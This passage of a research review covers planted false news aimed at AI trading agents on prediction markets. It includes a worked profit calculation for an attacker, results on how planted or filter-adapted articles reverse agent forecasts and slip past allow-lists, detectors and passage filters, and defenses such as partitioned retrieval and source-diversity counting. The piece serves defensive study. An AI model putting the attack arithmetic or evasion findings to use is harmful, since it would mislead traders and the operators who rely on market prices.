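Other researchers found no effect on prices. Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market?* (2018) reports an analysis of false articles in which share prices reacted no differently than in a matched group, over both short and long periods. The companies were tiny, averaging $41.3 million in market value, so company size doesn't explain the disagreement. With so few confirmed cases, the result may depend on which companies and articles were compared. *The ripple effect*, a larger statistical study, found that false news had a stronger influence on stocks that were harder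 to trade and during uncertain periods, which supports the view that market depth matters.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* found no evidence that people who commented on articles could tell which were false, and the site's editors had only modest success. In Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, the published version of the study, trading volume in small companies fell by 23.5% after the SEC's announcement exposed the fraud, as investors reacted less to all news on these sites, including genuine news. If traders left a prediction market after an attack in the same way, the market would become shallower, and the next attack would need less money from misled traders to move the price.

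### How well traders correct a manipulated price

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Participants received different pieces of information about an asset's value and traded with one another. Half of them also earned a bonus that grew with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up regardless of their information. The other participants knew that some traders wanted to raise the price, but not which ones. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, reports that these participants responded by accepting lower prices, and that the final prices were about as accurate as without the bonus.

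*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show how manipulation can make prices more accurate. A manipulator who buys at too high a price offers a profit to anyone who knows the true value. Research takes time and money, so more people will do it when they can win more from the manipulator. In the model, other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are about it, the more profitable informed trading becomes, and the more accurate the average price can be.

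Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, designed an experiment to favor manipulators. Eight traders each received a hint, correct two-thirds of the time, about whether a contract would pay 100 or nothing. Together the hints could be strong evidence. If six of the eight pointed to 100, the contract had about a 94% chance of paying 100. Separate participants, the forecasters, watched the trading and earned more the better they predicted the outcome. In 16 of 20 rounds, the market also included a manipulator who knew the true outcome, had plenty of money, lost nothing personally on bad trades and earned more when the forecasters were wrong.

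Deck and colleagues found that such manipulators could stop prices from reflecting the traders' information and could mislead the forecasters. The result may not generalize, because they ran only one session with manipulators, and one unusual group of traders could have affected every round. But the more optimistic experiments had not tested this kind of manipulator. Their manipulators lost money on bad trades and so had a reason to hold back.

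They also found that manipulators mostly distorted the prices of completed trades, while the offers still waiting in the order book remained informative. Someone who suspects manipulation should therefore look at the waiting offers as well as the last price.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether traders on a working exchange correct manipulated prices. They used 817 markets on Manifold, where people trade in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the markets pushed up and those pushed down, which would close if other traders fully corrected the prices.

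| Time after the trades | Remaining gap | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In markets where someone had traded in the previous day, the price recovered 51% of the move within a week, compared with 19% in other markets. Markets with at least the median number of traders recovered 33%, and the rest recovered 17%. Recovery was 47% when Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, had the same question and 23% when it didn't, though that difference could more easily be due to chance than the other two.

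Most of these markets were very small. The average one had 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 in donation value to move by 5 points. With so little money at stake, few people would bother to correct the price. In a follow-up, they moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, spending $15.72 per market on average. Prices may have recovered faster there, but a clear gap remained after six days. These results are weak evidence of how prices would respond in a Kalshi contract with millions of dollars at stake.

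Correction can also be much quicker. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their results with an experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed large bets on horses and canceled them shortly before the race. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racing bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be, whereas the price of a one-off political event is harder to judge. Operators can expect slower correction on unusual questions with few traders and no outside estimate.

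### When the correctors read the same story

Experiments on manipulation by trading are weaker evidence about planted news than they seem. When a manipulator buys contracts, other traders' beliefs stay the same, so they have a reason to sell if the price rises. A false report changes some of those beliefs, so the people and agents who would have corrected the price may buy too.

Suppose that every trader stakes the same fraction of the Kelly bet. The price then settles at the average forecast, weighted by each trader's money:

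price = *m* × *f* + (1 − *m*) × *t*,

where *m* is the share of money that the report has misled, *f* is the misled traders' forecast and *t* is everyone else's. If 40% of the money follows a false report to a forecast of 0.60 and the rest stays at 0.40, the price settles at $0.48. It will stay there until some of the misled traders change their minds or new money arrives, even if everyone else knows that the report is false.

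Traders who learn from the price also slow the correction. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who kept their own beliefs reversed about 40% of a manipulated price move, while those who adopted the market price as their belief reversed none of it. An agent that gives equal weight to its own estimate of 0.40 and a market price of $0.50 forecasts 0.45. It still bets against the price, but it stakes about half as much because the gap between its forecast and the price is half as large. One version of Raven-Agent uses the market price this way, which may improve its forecasts on ordinary days but would make it correct the price less during an attack.

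Hanson and Oprea's argument still applies if some traders can check the report and have enough money to act on what they learn. A mispriced contract gives them a financial reason to call the drug regulator or send someone to look at the marathon course. False news may even be easier to correct than a manipulator's trade, because a public denial can change every misled trader's mind at once, while a large purchase contains no claim to deny. The risk is greatest when nobody can check quickly, or when most of the traders who might correct the price are agents that search the same index.

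Agents that read the same story could also make the initial price move larger. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, a planted item led an agent with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money to trade about $16,000 of shares. In a prediction market with a depth of $2,000, one unopposed order of that size would move the price by 8 cents. A few such orders would push it up to the agents' forecast, where they would stop buying. More cautious agents would have less effect, and nobody has tested whether many agents would trade together.

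### An illustrative attack

The numbers in this example are invented. A contract trades at $0.40 and has a depth of $2,000. A planted article leads some agents to forecast 0.60. The attacker buys before the article appears and sells after the agents have traded.

| Event | Money | Price afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker buys 10,000 contracts at an average of $0.41 | $4,100 | $0.42 |
| Misled agents buy, and opponents sell | $30,000 bought, $12,000 sold | $0.51 |
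| The attacker sells 10,000 contracts at an average of $0.4975 | $4,975 | $0.485 |

The agents spend $18,000 more than their opponents, which raises the price by 9 cents. The attacker makes about $875 before fees.

It would take about 50 ordinary agents, all misled, to supply $30,000. This assumes each has $10,000 and stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet, which is about $775 at a price of $0.42 and $500 at $0.50. If a third of the agents following the contract find the article and believe it, about 150 have to be following it. Two agents as aggressive as Wang and Saxena's could supply the same amount.

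The attacker's own trades push the price up on the way in and down on the way out, and these effects almost cancel. The profit before fees is therefore close to

number of contracts × (misled money − opposing money) / depth,

with the last part measured in cents. It reaches zero only when opponents spend as much as the misled agents do. Fees help the defenders. With Kalshi's fee formula, buying and selling 10,000 contracts costs roughly $350. The table shows the attacker's profit for different amounts of opposing money, rounded to the nearest $25.

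| Opposing money | Profit before fees | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,475 | $1,125 |
| $12,000 | $875 | $525 |
| $24,000 | $300 | −$50 |
| $30,000 | $0 | −$350 |

After fees, the attacker breaks even when opponents spend about $23,000, or 77% of the misled money. An attack can therefore be profitable even when many traders are skeptical. If a quarter of the original $12,000 in opposing money belongs to agents that also believe the article, misled money rises to $33,000, opposing money falls to $9,000, and the price moves by 12 cents instead of 9.

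If the agents never retrieve the article, the attack fails, and the attacker sells at about the purchase price and loses $350 in fees. A successful attack makes $525, so the attacker has to succeed at least 40% of the time to break even, before counting the cost of publishing the article or any legal penalty. An attacker who can target many contracts only needs to profit on average.

The agents lose far more than the attacker gains. If their orders mix evenly with their opponents' as the price rises from $0.42 to $0.51, they buy about 64,500 contracts at an average price of about $0.465. Once the price returns to $0.40, they have lost about $4,200, nearly five times the attacker's profit. Most of that money goes to the traders who sold to them. An exchange that looks only for accounts with large profits could therefore miss an attack that caused serious losses.

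### Changing the depth and the delay

In a deeper market, the same spending by misled agents moves the price less. With a depth of $10,000, the agents' extra $18,000 raises the price by 1.8 cents. The attacker makes about $180 before fees and loses about $160 after them. Buying more contracts doesn't help, because the fees grow with the number of contracts. The price has to rise by about 3.5 cents to cover the fees on each contract. For that to happen, the agents must outspend their opponents by about $7,000 at a depth of $2,000, or about $35,000 at a depth of $10,000. An exchange could use these thresholds, adjusted for its own fees, to decide which contracts to watch most closely.

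A very shallow market helps the attacker less than the formula suggests. With a depth of $500, the attacker's purchase of 10,000 contracts raises the price to $0.49 before any agent reads the article. The agents stop buying when the price reaches their forecast of 0.60, having outspent their opponents by only about $5,500. Selling the 10,000 contracts then pushes the price down sharply. The attacker makes about $1,000 before fees, only slightly more than at four times the depth. The distortion is worse for everyone else, though, because anyone reading the price would see a 60% chance instead of the earlier 40%.

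A correction that comes after the attacker has sold helps people who rely on the price, but it doesn't reduce the attacker's profit. If the attacker sells late and half of the remaining price move disappears every 30 minutes, the profit after fees falls from $525 at the peak to about $100 after half an hour, and to nothing after about 40 minutes. If the price recovered as slowly as the average in Rasooly and Rozzi's first experiment, the attacker could wait a week and still make about $650 before fees.

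An early correction can prevent most of the trading. Suppose the agents check the news every 30 minutes, at different times, and a denial reaches all of them 10 minutes after the article appears. By then about a third of them have traded. If opposing traders have also spent a third of their total, the agents have outspent them by $6,000 and the price has risen by 3 cents. Even if the attacker sells immediately, the $300 profit doesn't cover the fees.

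These calculations assume the depth stays constant and the attacker finds buyers at the displayed price. Both assumptions may fail within minutes of surprising news. An operator should repeat the calculation with a high and a low value for each input. The largest unknown is usually the amount of money controlled by agents that could be misled, since exchanges don't publish it.

### Attackers who want to change a decision

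Some attackers have more to gain outside the market. Chen and colleagues give the example of a health agency that runs a prediction market on the coming flu season and uses the price to decide how many vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker could lose money on its trades and still profit overall if a higher price led the agency to order more. Chen and colleagues also cite the 1999 Berlin state elections, in which a party emailed its members to encourage them to buy its contracts to influence voters, and the price rose for a time.

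For such an attacker, the expected payoff is

trading profit + *V* × Δ*q* − costs − expected penalties,

where *V* is what the attacker gains if the decision goes the right way, and Δ*q* is how much the attack raises the chance of that. Expected penalties are the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

The company from the first section uses a decision market to choose between a spring and an autumn launch. Suppose a supplier would earn an extra $200,000 from a spring launch, and an attack would raise the chance of one by 5 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 to the supplier. If the attack loses $4,000 on trades, costs $1,000 to carry out and carries a 1% risk of a $300,000 penalty, the expected payoff is −$4,000 + $10,000 − $1,000 − $3,000, or $2,000. Without the $10,000 gain, the supplier would expect to lose $8,000. Fees and opposing traders can make an attack for trading profit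 unattractive, but they may not be enough to stop this one.

The size of Δ*q* depends mostly on how close the decision is. If the market forecasts sales of $10.2 million after a spring launch and $10.1 million after an autumn launch, a small distortion can reverse the choice. If the forecasts are $12 million and $8 million, the same distortion probably changes nothing. Decision makers should therefore be most suspicious of late news when two options have nearly equal forecasts.

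Canceled trades can make this kind of attack cheaper. Suppose the supplier spreads false news that lowers the autumn forecast and sells autumn contracts to reinforce it. If the decision is for spring, all the autumn trades are canceled and both the supplier and the misled agents get their money back. The agents' trading records then show no loss and give the operator no reason to investigate.

One remedy is to choose partly at random, so that the company sometimes launches on the date with the lower forecast and the supplier's trades count. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner et al.) describes this as a way to add risk for manipulators, but notes that always choosing the option with the better forecast leads to better decisions when manipulation isn't a serious problem. A company may be reluctant to launch on the date with the lower forecast when it doesn't know whether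 anyone is manipulating the market.

Chen and colleagues studied whether a market can still reveal the truth when one trader has an outside motive. In their model, two traders with private information each trade once, in turn, with an automated market maker. The first trader also earns more outside the market if the final price is higher. If the second trader knows about this motive, the first can sometimes prove that favorable information is genuine by making a trade that would be too expensive for a trader faking such information.

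The market maker's pricing rule makes it possible to calculate that expense. A trader who believes the probability is *q* but moves the price to *r* expects to lose

*b* × [*q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*))]

compared with moving it honestly to *q*. Here *b* sets the scale of the market, and ln is the natural logarithm. Let *b* be $1,000, and suppose that the vaccine maker's information implies either a 40% or a 60% chance of a severe season. Convincing the other trader that the chance is 60% is worth $150 to the company. If its information really does imply 60%, it can move the price to $0.67, at an expected cost of about $11. If its information implies 40%, the same move would cost about $152, more than it would gain. The other trader can therefore conclude that a company willing to go to $0.67 is telling the truth, and can then correct the exaggerated price.

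This works only if the other trader knows about the motive. Chen and colleagues showed that when traders are unsure whether an outside motive exists, and that motive could be large, no such proof is possible and the final price loses some of the information. An anonymous person planting news creates a similar uncertainty. Publishing a false article also costs about as much as publishing a true one, so unlike an expensive trade, the article gives a careful reader no evidence that its author believes it.

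Some organizations have used market prices in ways that would give traders a motive outside the market to manipulate them. According to Chen and colleagues, GE Energy let employees trade contracts on new technology ideas in 2005 and 2006 and gave research funding to the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days. An employee whose project needed the money could gain far more from the funding than from the trades. Averaging over five days would have forced a manipulator to keep the price high for longer, but a false report that nobody could disprove within the week might have kept it high without further effort.

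## Filtering and diversifying sources

An operator can keep planted articles away from the model by restricting what the agent reads or by removing suspicious passages after each search. The operator can also accept that some will get through and limit how much any one of them can affect a forecast. These measures affect genuine news too, and there is no attack on most days, so an operator will face their drawbacks far more often than benefit from them.

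Zhang and Stadie measured the side effects of each defense by running it with no planted article present and counting how many decisions changed. A decision was up, down or "no call", which meant the forecast was too small to act on. They also re-ran the undefended system to see how many decisions changed through random variation alone. Lu and Zhang mostly measured side effects with the Brier score. Every defense that either pair tested was weaker against planted articles designed with that defense in mind.

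### Publisher allow-lists

An allow-list names the publishers whose articles the agent may read, and code drops everything else before it reaches the model. Lu and Zhang kept the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers in their archive. When five planted articles per question came from unlisted publishers, 14% of opposing forecasts switched sides with the list, about as many as switch by chance, compared with 74% without it. The Brier score on clean runs hardly changed, from 0.250 to 0.248.

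The list gave no protection when the planted articles carried the names of listed publishers, and 77% of opposing forecasts switched. In a crawled archive, the publisher's name can be just text that arrives with the article, so the operator should check the list against the address from which its own software fetched the page.

Checking a page's address does little to establish who wrote the text if the site lets outsiders publish. On Reddit, for example, millions of authors share one address. Zhang and Stadie did not test an allow-list, but they expect one to admit the paid press-release wires that their attacker would use. An operator can reduce this problem by listing only parts of sites, such as a newspaper's own reporting but not its press-release pages or comments.

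Anyone whose search service returns page addresses can use an allow-list. Although the Brier score did not change, the list may make forecasts less accurate for some contracts, because a list of frequent publishers favors large publishers. A trader in local elections could lose access to the only newspaper that covers the town council.

### Detecting machine-written text

Many attackers will use a language model to write their articles, and such text tends to have low perplexity, meaning that a model can easily predict its words. If a model gives each successive word in a passage a one-in-eight chance, the passage has a perplexity of 8.

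In Lu and Zhang's archive, the median score was 2.9 for planted articles and 8.9 for genuine news. A cutoff that removed 5% of genuine articles also removed every planted one, or 92% of them when a different model did the scoring. The filter removed only 31% of a second batch of planted articles, which were written to be harder to detect. The articles it missed still switched 67% of opposing forecasts.

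Zhang and colleagues had worse results with text planted on pages that users can edit. They tested three detectors on 300 altered search snippets and 300 genuine ones. Given one of each, the detectors would pick out the altered snippet 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The altered snippets were mostly genuine text with a short addition, which left little to detect. The altered snippets were also slightly more predictable than the genuine ones, so a filter built to remove the garbled text used in older attacks would have discarded the wrong snippets.

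Whole articles can also pass a detector. Zhang and Stadie ran one on 230 articles drafted for their prediction-market questions, and 226 fell within the normal range for genuine news.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not establish whether an article is true, because an honest newsroom can draft an earnings report with a language model and someone can write a deliberately false one by hand. The test takes few resources and anyone can run it, but it is better used to flag articles for closer review than to delete them.

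### Passage filtering

In passage filtering, a model reads each retrieved passage separately and judges whether it is fabricated. The agent then forecasts from the remaining passages. Microsoft and NVIDIA sell or distribute tools that screen retrieved text in a similar way, but these tools detect hidden instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant material, not false news.

Zhang and Stadie told the forecasting model the date and had it judge what to filter out. When they forced one planted article into the context, filtering cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%. The filter removed 99.7% of the planted articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles used as controls.

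The models could not check events that happened after their training, so true and invented news looked alike to them. In a separate test, four models called between 20% (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 68% (Claude Sonnet 5) of genuine passages fabricated. But when Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. The models are therefore much better at ranking passages by how suspicious they look than at deciding whether any of them is false, but an agent in live use is not told how many passages are fabricated.

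With the filter on and no attack, 27% of decisions changed, compared with 18% in a re-run without the filter. Accuracy did not measurably fall, although the test could not have detected a drop of a few points. Of the clean forecasts that were confident enough to act on without the filter, only 37% were still confident enough, and on the same side, with it. For a trader, the filter's main drawback is probably missed opportunities rather than bad trades.

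Any operator can add such a filter, even one who relies on a commercial search service. It takes one extra model call per passage. For the three research agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, screening every retrieved page would have increased model calls by 33% to 61%, while screening only user-written pages would have increased them by 7% to 11%.

Articles adapted to the filter got past it about two-thirds of the time, and the reversal rate was 32% with or without it. The filter was still useful because these articles were much less persuasive than the ones it caught. It would reduce the reversal rate an attacker could achieve from 74% to 32%.

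### Partitioned retrieval

Partitioned retrieval splits the evidence into separate parts, forecasts once from each and reports the median. The idea comes from RobustRAG, a method for answering questions from retrieved text presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). RobustRAG has a model answer from each group of passages separately, then combines the answers so that a few bad ones can't decide the result.

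The simplest way to use several sources as a defense is to get an answer from each passage separately and choose the most common one. Suppose an agent reads ten passages and an attacker controls one. If the nine genuine passages produce six votes for yes and three for no, the attacker can only narrow the result to six to four. In general, the attacker can't change the winner if its lead among the genuine votes exceeds the number of planted passages. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows how the system works.

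When one passage in ten was planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to up to 71% of multiple-choice news questions. For short written answers, which are harder to combine, the figure was 26% to 38%. It fell to zero when five in ten were planted. The method assumes that useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, and it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

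When the runs produce probabilities, taking their median serves the same purpose as a vote. Suppose eight runs put the chance of the drug's approval at 0.26, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35, for a median of 0.30. If a planted article raises one of the 0.30 forecasts to 0.90, the median moves only to 0.305, while the average rises from 0.30 to 0.38. With three planted forecasts out of eight, the median still lies within the range of the genuine ones, but an attacker who plants five controls the median.

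Zhang and Stadie divided their archive into eight parts and limited each of eight runs to its own part. A planted article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts when all eight runs read it and 14% when only one did. That comparison overstates the benefit of the defense, because some undefended runs would have missed the article in an ordinary search. When the systems searched for themselves on ForecastBench questions, dividing the archive cut reversals from 22% to 14%.

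On clean runs, partitioning changed 21% of decisions, while re-running the same eight-run system without partitioning changed 9%. Partitioning also reduced the response to genuine new articles by about a third, because a true scoop, like a false one, sits in one part of the archive. With four planted articles per question instead of one, reversals rose from 15% to 38%, and the partitioned system was no safer than the ordinary one.

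### Combining the filter and the partition

Zhang and Stadie then ran the filter inside each of the eight parts. Each forecast needed 48 model calls: 40 to judge five passages in each part, and eight to forecast. The table shows the reversal rate as they added articles adapted to get past the filter. About 9% of opposing forecasts reverse by chance in this system.

| Planted articles per question | Partitioned retrieval alone | With passage filtering |
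|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 17% | 7% |
| 8 | 18% | 14% |
| 16 | 26% | 18% |

The combination worked against four articles but less well against more. The numbers are rough because each row covers only 41 to 46 questions. With no attack, the combination changed 29% of clean decisions and removed 39% of genuine passages, and the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. An operator might accept these effects for a few thinly traded contracts with large positions, but probably not for everything the agent trades.

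Zhang and Stadie's version of partitioned retrieval works only for operators who control their own archive, because nobody can divide the open web into eight parts. They conclude that other operators can't use partitioned retrieval, but an operator with no control over the search index can still split the results after the search, as Xiang and colleagues did with pages from Google. This gives weaker protection, because several planted articles can take up many of the places in a single set of results.

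Lu and Zhang tested a version of this, forecasting once from each retrieved article and once from none. With one planted article per question, 18% of opposing forecasts switched sides, compared with 56% without the defense. With five planted articles, which supplied most of the roughly seven forecasts per question, 52% switched, compared with 74% without the defense. When no articles were planted, the defense improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because these small models had tended to raise their forecasts whenever they read more articles. A stronger forecaster without this bias might not improve as much.

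Reporting only the median also hides disagreement. If six runs forecast 0.30 and two forecast 0.90, two parts of the archive contain something the others lack, and someone should find out what. Lu and Zhang propose a system that reports more uncertainty when its separate forecasts disagree, but they have not tested it.

### Newer ways to screen retrieved text

In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), one model answers the question from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and prefers highly ranked documents in a tie. For 20 documents, it checks about a million possible sets, which takes milliseconds.

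Shen and colleagues proved that if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors, the chance that the defense keeps a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. In a test on current-affairs questions with ten documents, a hidden instruction in the top result cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77% to 49%. The defense raised accuracy under attack to 70% and lowered it to 76% when there was no attack. Planted false statements gave similar results.

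The method's assumptions fit breaking news poorly. A false report that a regulator approved a drug this morning doesn't contradict last week's article about the trial, because that article has no information about this morning. If the checker does find a conflict, older articles will usually outnumber newer ones, so the method would also reject true news. A high search rank may not indicate reliability either. In Lu and Zhang's archive, which ranked articles by how closely they matched the search, the highest-ranked planted article had an average rank of 3.4. A commercial search engine uses much more than similarity to rank results, so it may do better.

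*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) applies three filters in sequence. The first keeps the largest cluster of similar documents. The second removes documents whose opening closely repeats the question, a common trick for getting a planted document retrieved. The third compares each document with what the model learned in training. On one set of factual questions, the first two filters cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% and added about 12 milliseconds. When the planted documents no longer repeated the question, 32% of attacks succeeded. The third filter cut that to 15% but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

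*TRIS* offers no formal guarantee, and some of its filters suit a trading agent less well than others. The first filter discarded about 17 of every 50 documents, most of them genuine. The second provided most of the protection in the main test, but it looks for documents that repeat the question, which a planted news article doesn't need to do. The third can't help with events that the model never learned about. On ten questions about such events, it gave no verdict and removed no documents.

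*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from several small subsets of the retrieved texts. Its standard test used eight texts, at most one of which was planted. There are no published results for any of these newer methods on probability forecasts.

### Counting independent sources

Confirmation by a second source is the traditional remedy for a doubtful report, and it requires a way to count sources. The origin of a claim is the place where it entered the news, such as a reporter who attended a meeting, a document or a press release. Let *O*ᵢ be the set of origins on which report *i* relies for the claim. The source diversity of *n* reports is then

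*D* = |*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₙ|,

which is the number of different origins behind all of them together.

Suppose ten outlets report that an advisory panel has backed the drug in the example contract. Eight of them reprint one wire report, whose author attended the meeting. The ninth interviewed a panel member, and the tenth read the official minutes. The agent has ten articles but only three sources. If the wire's author and the ninth outlet had relied on the same company press release, it would have two.

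Treating copies as separate evidence can make an agent far too confident. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.30 probability of approval, and a report like the wire's is five times as likely to appear if approval is coming as if it isn't. One such report should raise the forecast to 0.68. An agent that counts the eight reprints as eight independent reports would multiply the odds by five for each one, raising its forecast above 0.99999.

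Copies also crowd out other evidence when they all go into the model's context. The effective number of sources, 1/Σ*s*ₖ², where *s*ₖ is the share of articles from origin *k*, accounts for this. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.5. Showing the model one article from each origin raises it to three.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models accept false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate barely changed between one report and three reprints, but it accepted every claim after three reports in different words. When told in a note that the reprints all came from one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, while phi4 mostly ignored the note. An operator should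 therefore group copies of a story in code instead of relying on the model to discount them.

Search products also cite copies of the same evidence as if they were separate sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed an automatic correctness check, but a third cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original evidence.

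### Tracing and grouping copies

Metales and colleagues looked for copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because they had only a sample of the archive and it left out many of the matching articles. Of 150 linked pairs, 52 were agency stories, 40 were shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were other syndication and eight came from press releases. One was a republished article, and the other 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices.

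An operator can group an agent's articles in four steps:

1. **Remove standard text.** Metales and colleagues deleted any line that appeared in at least 20 articles. This raised the share of correct matches in their labelled sample from 82% to 97%.

2. **Compare the wording.** The program lists every run of five consecutive words in each article and divides the number of runs two articles share by the number that appear in either. If each has 300 runs and they share 240, the result is 240/360, or 0.67. Metales and colleagues linked articles at 0.6 or above. This caught 92% of reprints that someone had shortened and stripped of their credits.

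3. **Compare the facts.** The wording test missed every copy that a language model had rewritten. For those, the program can check how many of the people, places and organizations in the later article are missing from the earlier one. Someone who did their own reporting usually brings new names. This separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognized only 17% of the ordinary articles in which journalists had reworked another outlet's story.

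4. **Read the credits.** Agency names, shared owners, links and phrases such as "according to a statement" can reveal an origin that the text comparison missed. If nobody can tell where an article got its claim, the safe choice is not to count it as another source.

The agent then reads one article from each group, preferably the earliest. Metales and colleagues tested the automatic part of this on about 15,000 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Before the grouping, Phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With one report per group, it accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies, 14% when they were rewrites and 34% when the rewrites were better disguised. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points with one of the two models they tested and by 10 points with the other.

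Grouping can't detect outlets that secretly agree on a false story and each write their own version. Metales and colleagues leave that problem open. Different wording, owners and names are only signs of independence, and an attacker with enough time can produce all three.

### Why more agents don't mean more sources

Ten agents that read the same wire report have one source between them. Their forecasts may differ, but they share any error in the report. If each forecast has error variance σ² and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of *n* forecasts is

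σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 18% of the variance. With a correlation of 1, it removes none.

Giving each agent its own searches may not help much, because Zhang and colleagues found that different searches often lead to the same pages. Extra searches can also seem to confirm a planted article by returning it again. When the supervisor in Zhang and Stadie's version of the AIA system ran its own searches, it overruled the ten agents in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those, it moved toward the planted article, which its searches had returned each time.

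Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either, because the models in the earlier tests reacted to planted articles in much the same way. To add diversity, an operator has to give the agents feeds with different origins, such as a news agency, the regulator's announcements and a local reporter's work. The operator can then compute *D* for each forecast from the logs and record it beside the probability.

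### Waiting for confirmation

The simplest rule based on source diversity is to trade on a surprising report only once *D* reaches two. This would stop a single planted article and, if the grouping works, any number of copies of it. Anyone can apply the rule, including operators who use a commercial search service.

Traders will object that the price will have moved and the profit will be gone by the time a second source appears. Suppose the drug contract trades at $0.40 when a report of approval appears. If the report is true, the contract is worth $0.95, and its price will be $0.80 by the time a second source confirms the report. If the report is false, the price returns to $0.40 and the agent sells. Let *p* be the chance that the report is true.

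A fast agent that buys at $0.50 gains $0.45 if the report is true and loses $0.10 if it is false. Waiting would gain $0.15 if the report is true. Before fees, buying at once is better whenever *p* is above 25%, so the objection is right for this agent.

A slower agent finds the report when the price has reached $0.75. Buying at once gains $0.20 or loses $0.35, so it beats waiting only if *p* is above 87.5%. Many current AI traders are closer to this case, since they check the news every 15 to 45 minutes and depend on a search index that takes time to update. By the time they find a report, they have missed most of the early profit, so they lose little more by waiting.

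Even the slow agent should buy at once on a report from a source that is right 99% of the time. It therefore makes sense to require confirmation only when *p* is doubtful, meaning that the report has one origin, a stranger could have written it, and the settlement source doesn't show the event yet. Contracts that settle within days need the most care, because planted articles had a larger effect on short-term forecasts and a second source has less time to appear. An agent can also take a small position and add to it later, within its position cap.

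Nobody has tested how well such a rule works for an AI trader. Lu and Zhang recommend confirmation by independent sources, as do Zhang and Stadie, but neither pair measured how many attacks it would stop or how much genuine news the agent would miss. An operator can use past contracts to estimate how much news would be missed, by recording for each major piece of news when the first report appeared, when a second independent one did, and how far the price moved between them.

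Zhang and Stadie also propose a rule that gives less weight to events with a single source. The AIA supervisor already flagged thin sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, but it replaced the average in only 10 of 300 runs with the article forced in. A rule that acted on these flags would need no extra model calls. Zhang and Stadie have not tested this rule, a filter that searches for its own evidence, or a way for web-searching agents to keep sources separate.

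### Verified provenance

Provenance is the record of where a text came from and what happened to it on the way. An operator can verify it with a digital signature. The publisher signs each article with a secret key, and the operator's software checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a word. A weaker alternative is to fetch the article from the publisher's domain over an encrypted connection.

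Both methods would stop a stranger from passing off an article as the work of a well-known agency, the tactic that defeated the allow-list in Lu and Zhang's test. A signature would also reveal any change to the text by an aggregator or a compromised tool server. The check has to run in code, because changing the publisher's label made no difference to Lu and Zhang's forecaster.

Neither method would have stopped the false Walmart release, which came through a real press-release wire. In May 2015, someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the SEC's own filing system, and Avon's shares rose 20%, according to an SEC announcement that Zhang and Stadie cite. An agent that trusted every document from EDGAR would have bought. The operator needs to know who can submit material to a verified channel and what checks they must pass.

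Signed feeds are practical mainly for operators who can buy news directly from publishers or read official announcements at their source. An operator who uses a commercial search service can fetch each page again from its original address before the agent trades on it. No published test shows how much either step would protect an AI trader, or how much useful news the trader would miss by ignoring text it can't verify. Small outlets, witnesses and local reporters, who are sometimes the first to know about an event, are the least likely to sign their work.

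## Limiting what one news item can do to a trade

Some false reports will get past any filter, so an operator should also design the agent to prevent any single report from triggering a large trade. Several agents can weigh the report before one of them trades, code can discount the agent's forecast by the chance that the report is false, and a position cap can limit the size of the order. Researchers have mostly tested the multi-agent arrangements, and their results conflict.

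### Teams of agents

Wang and Saxena gave the same false items to a single agent and to three teams, each of which ended in the same trader:

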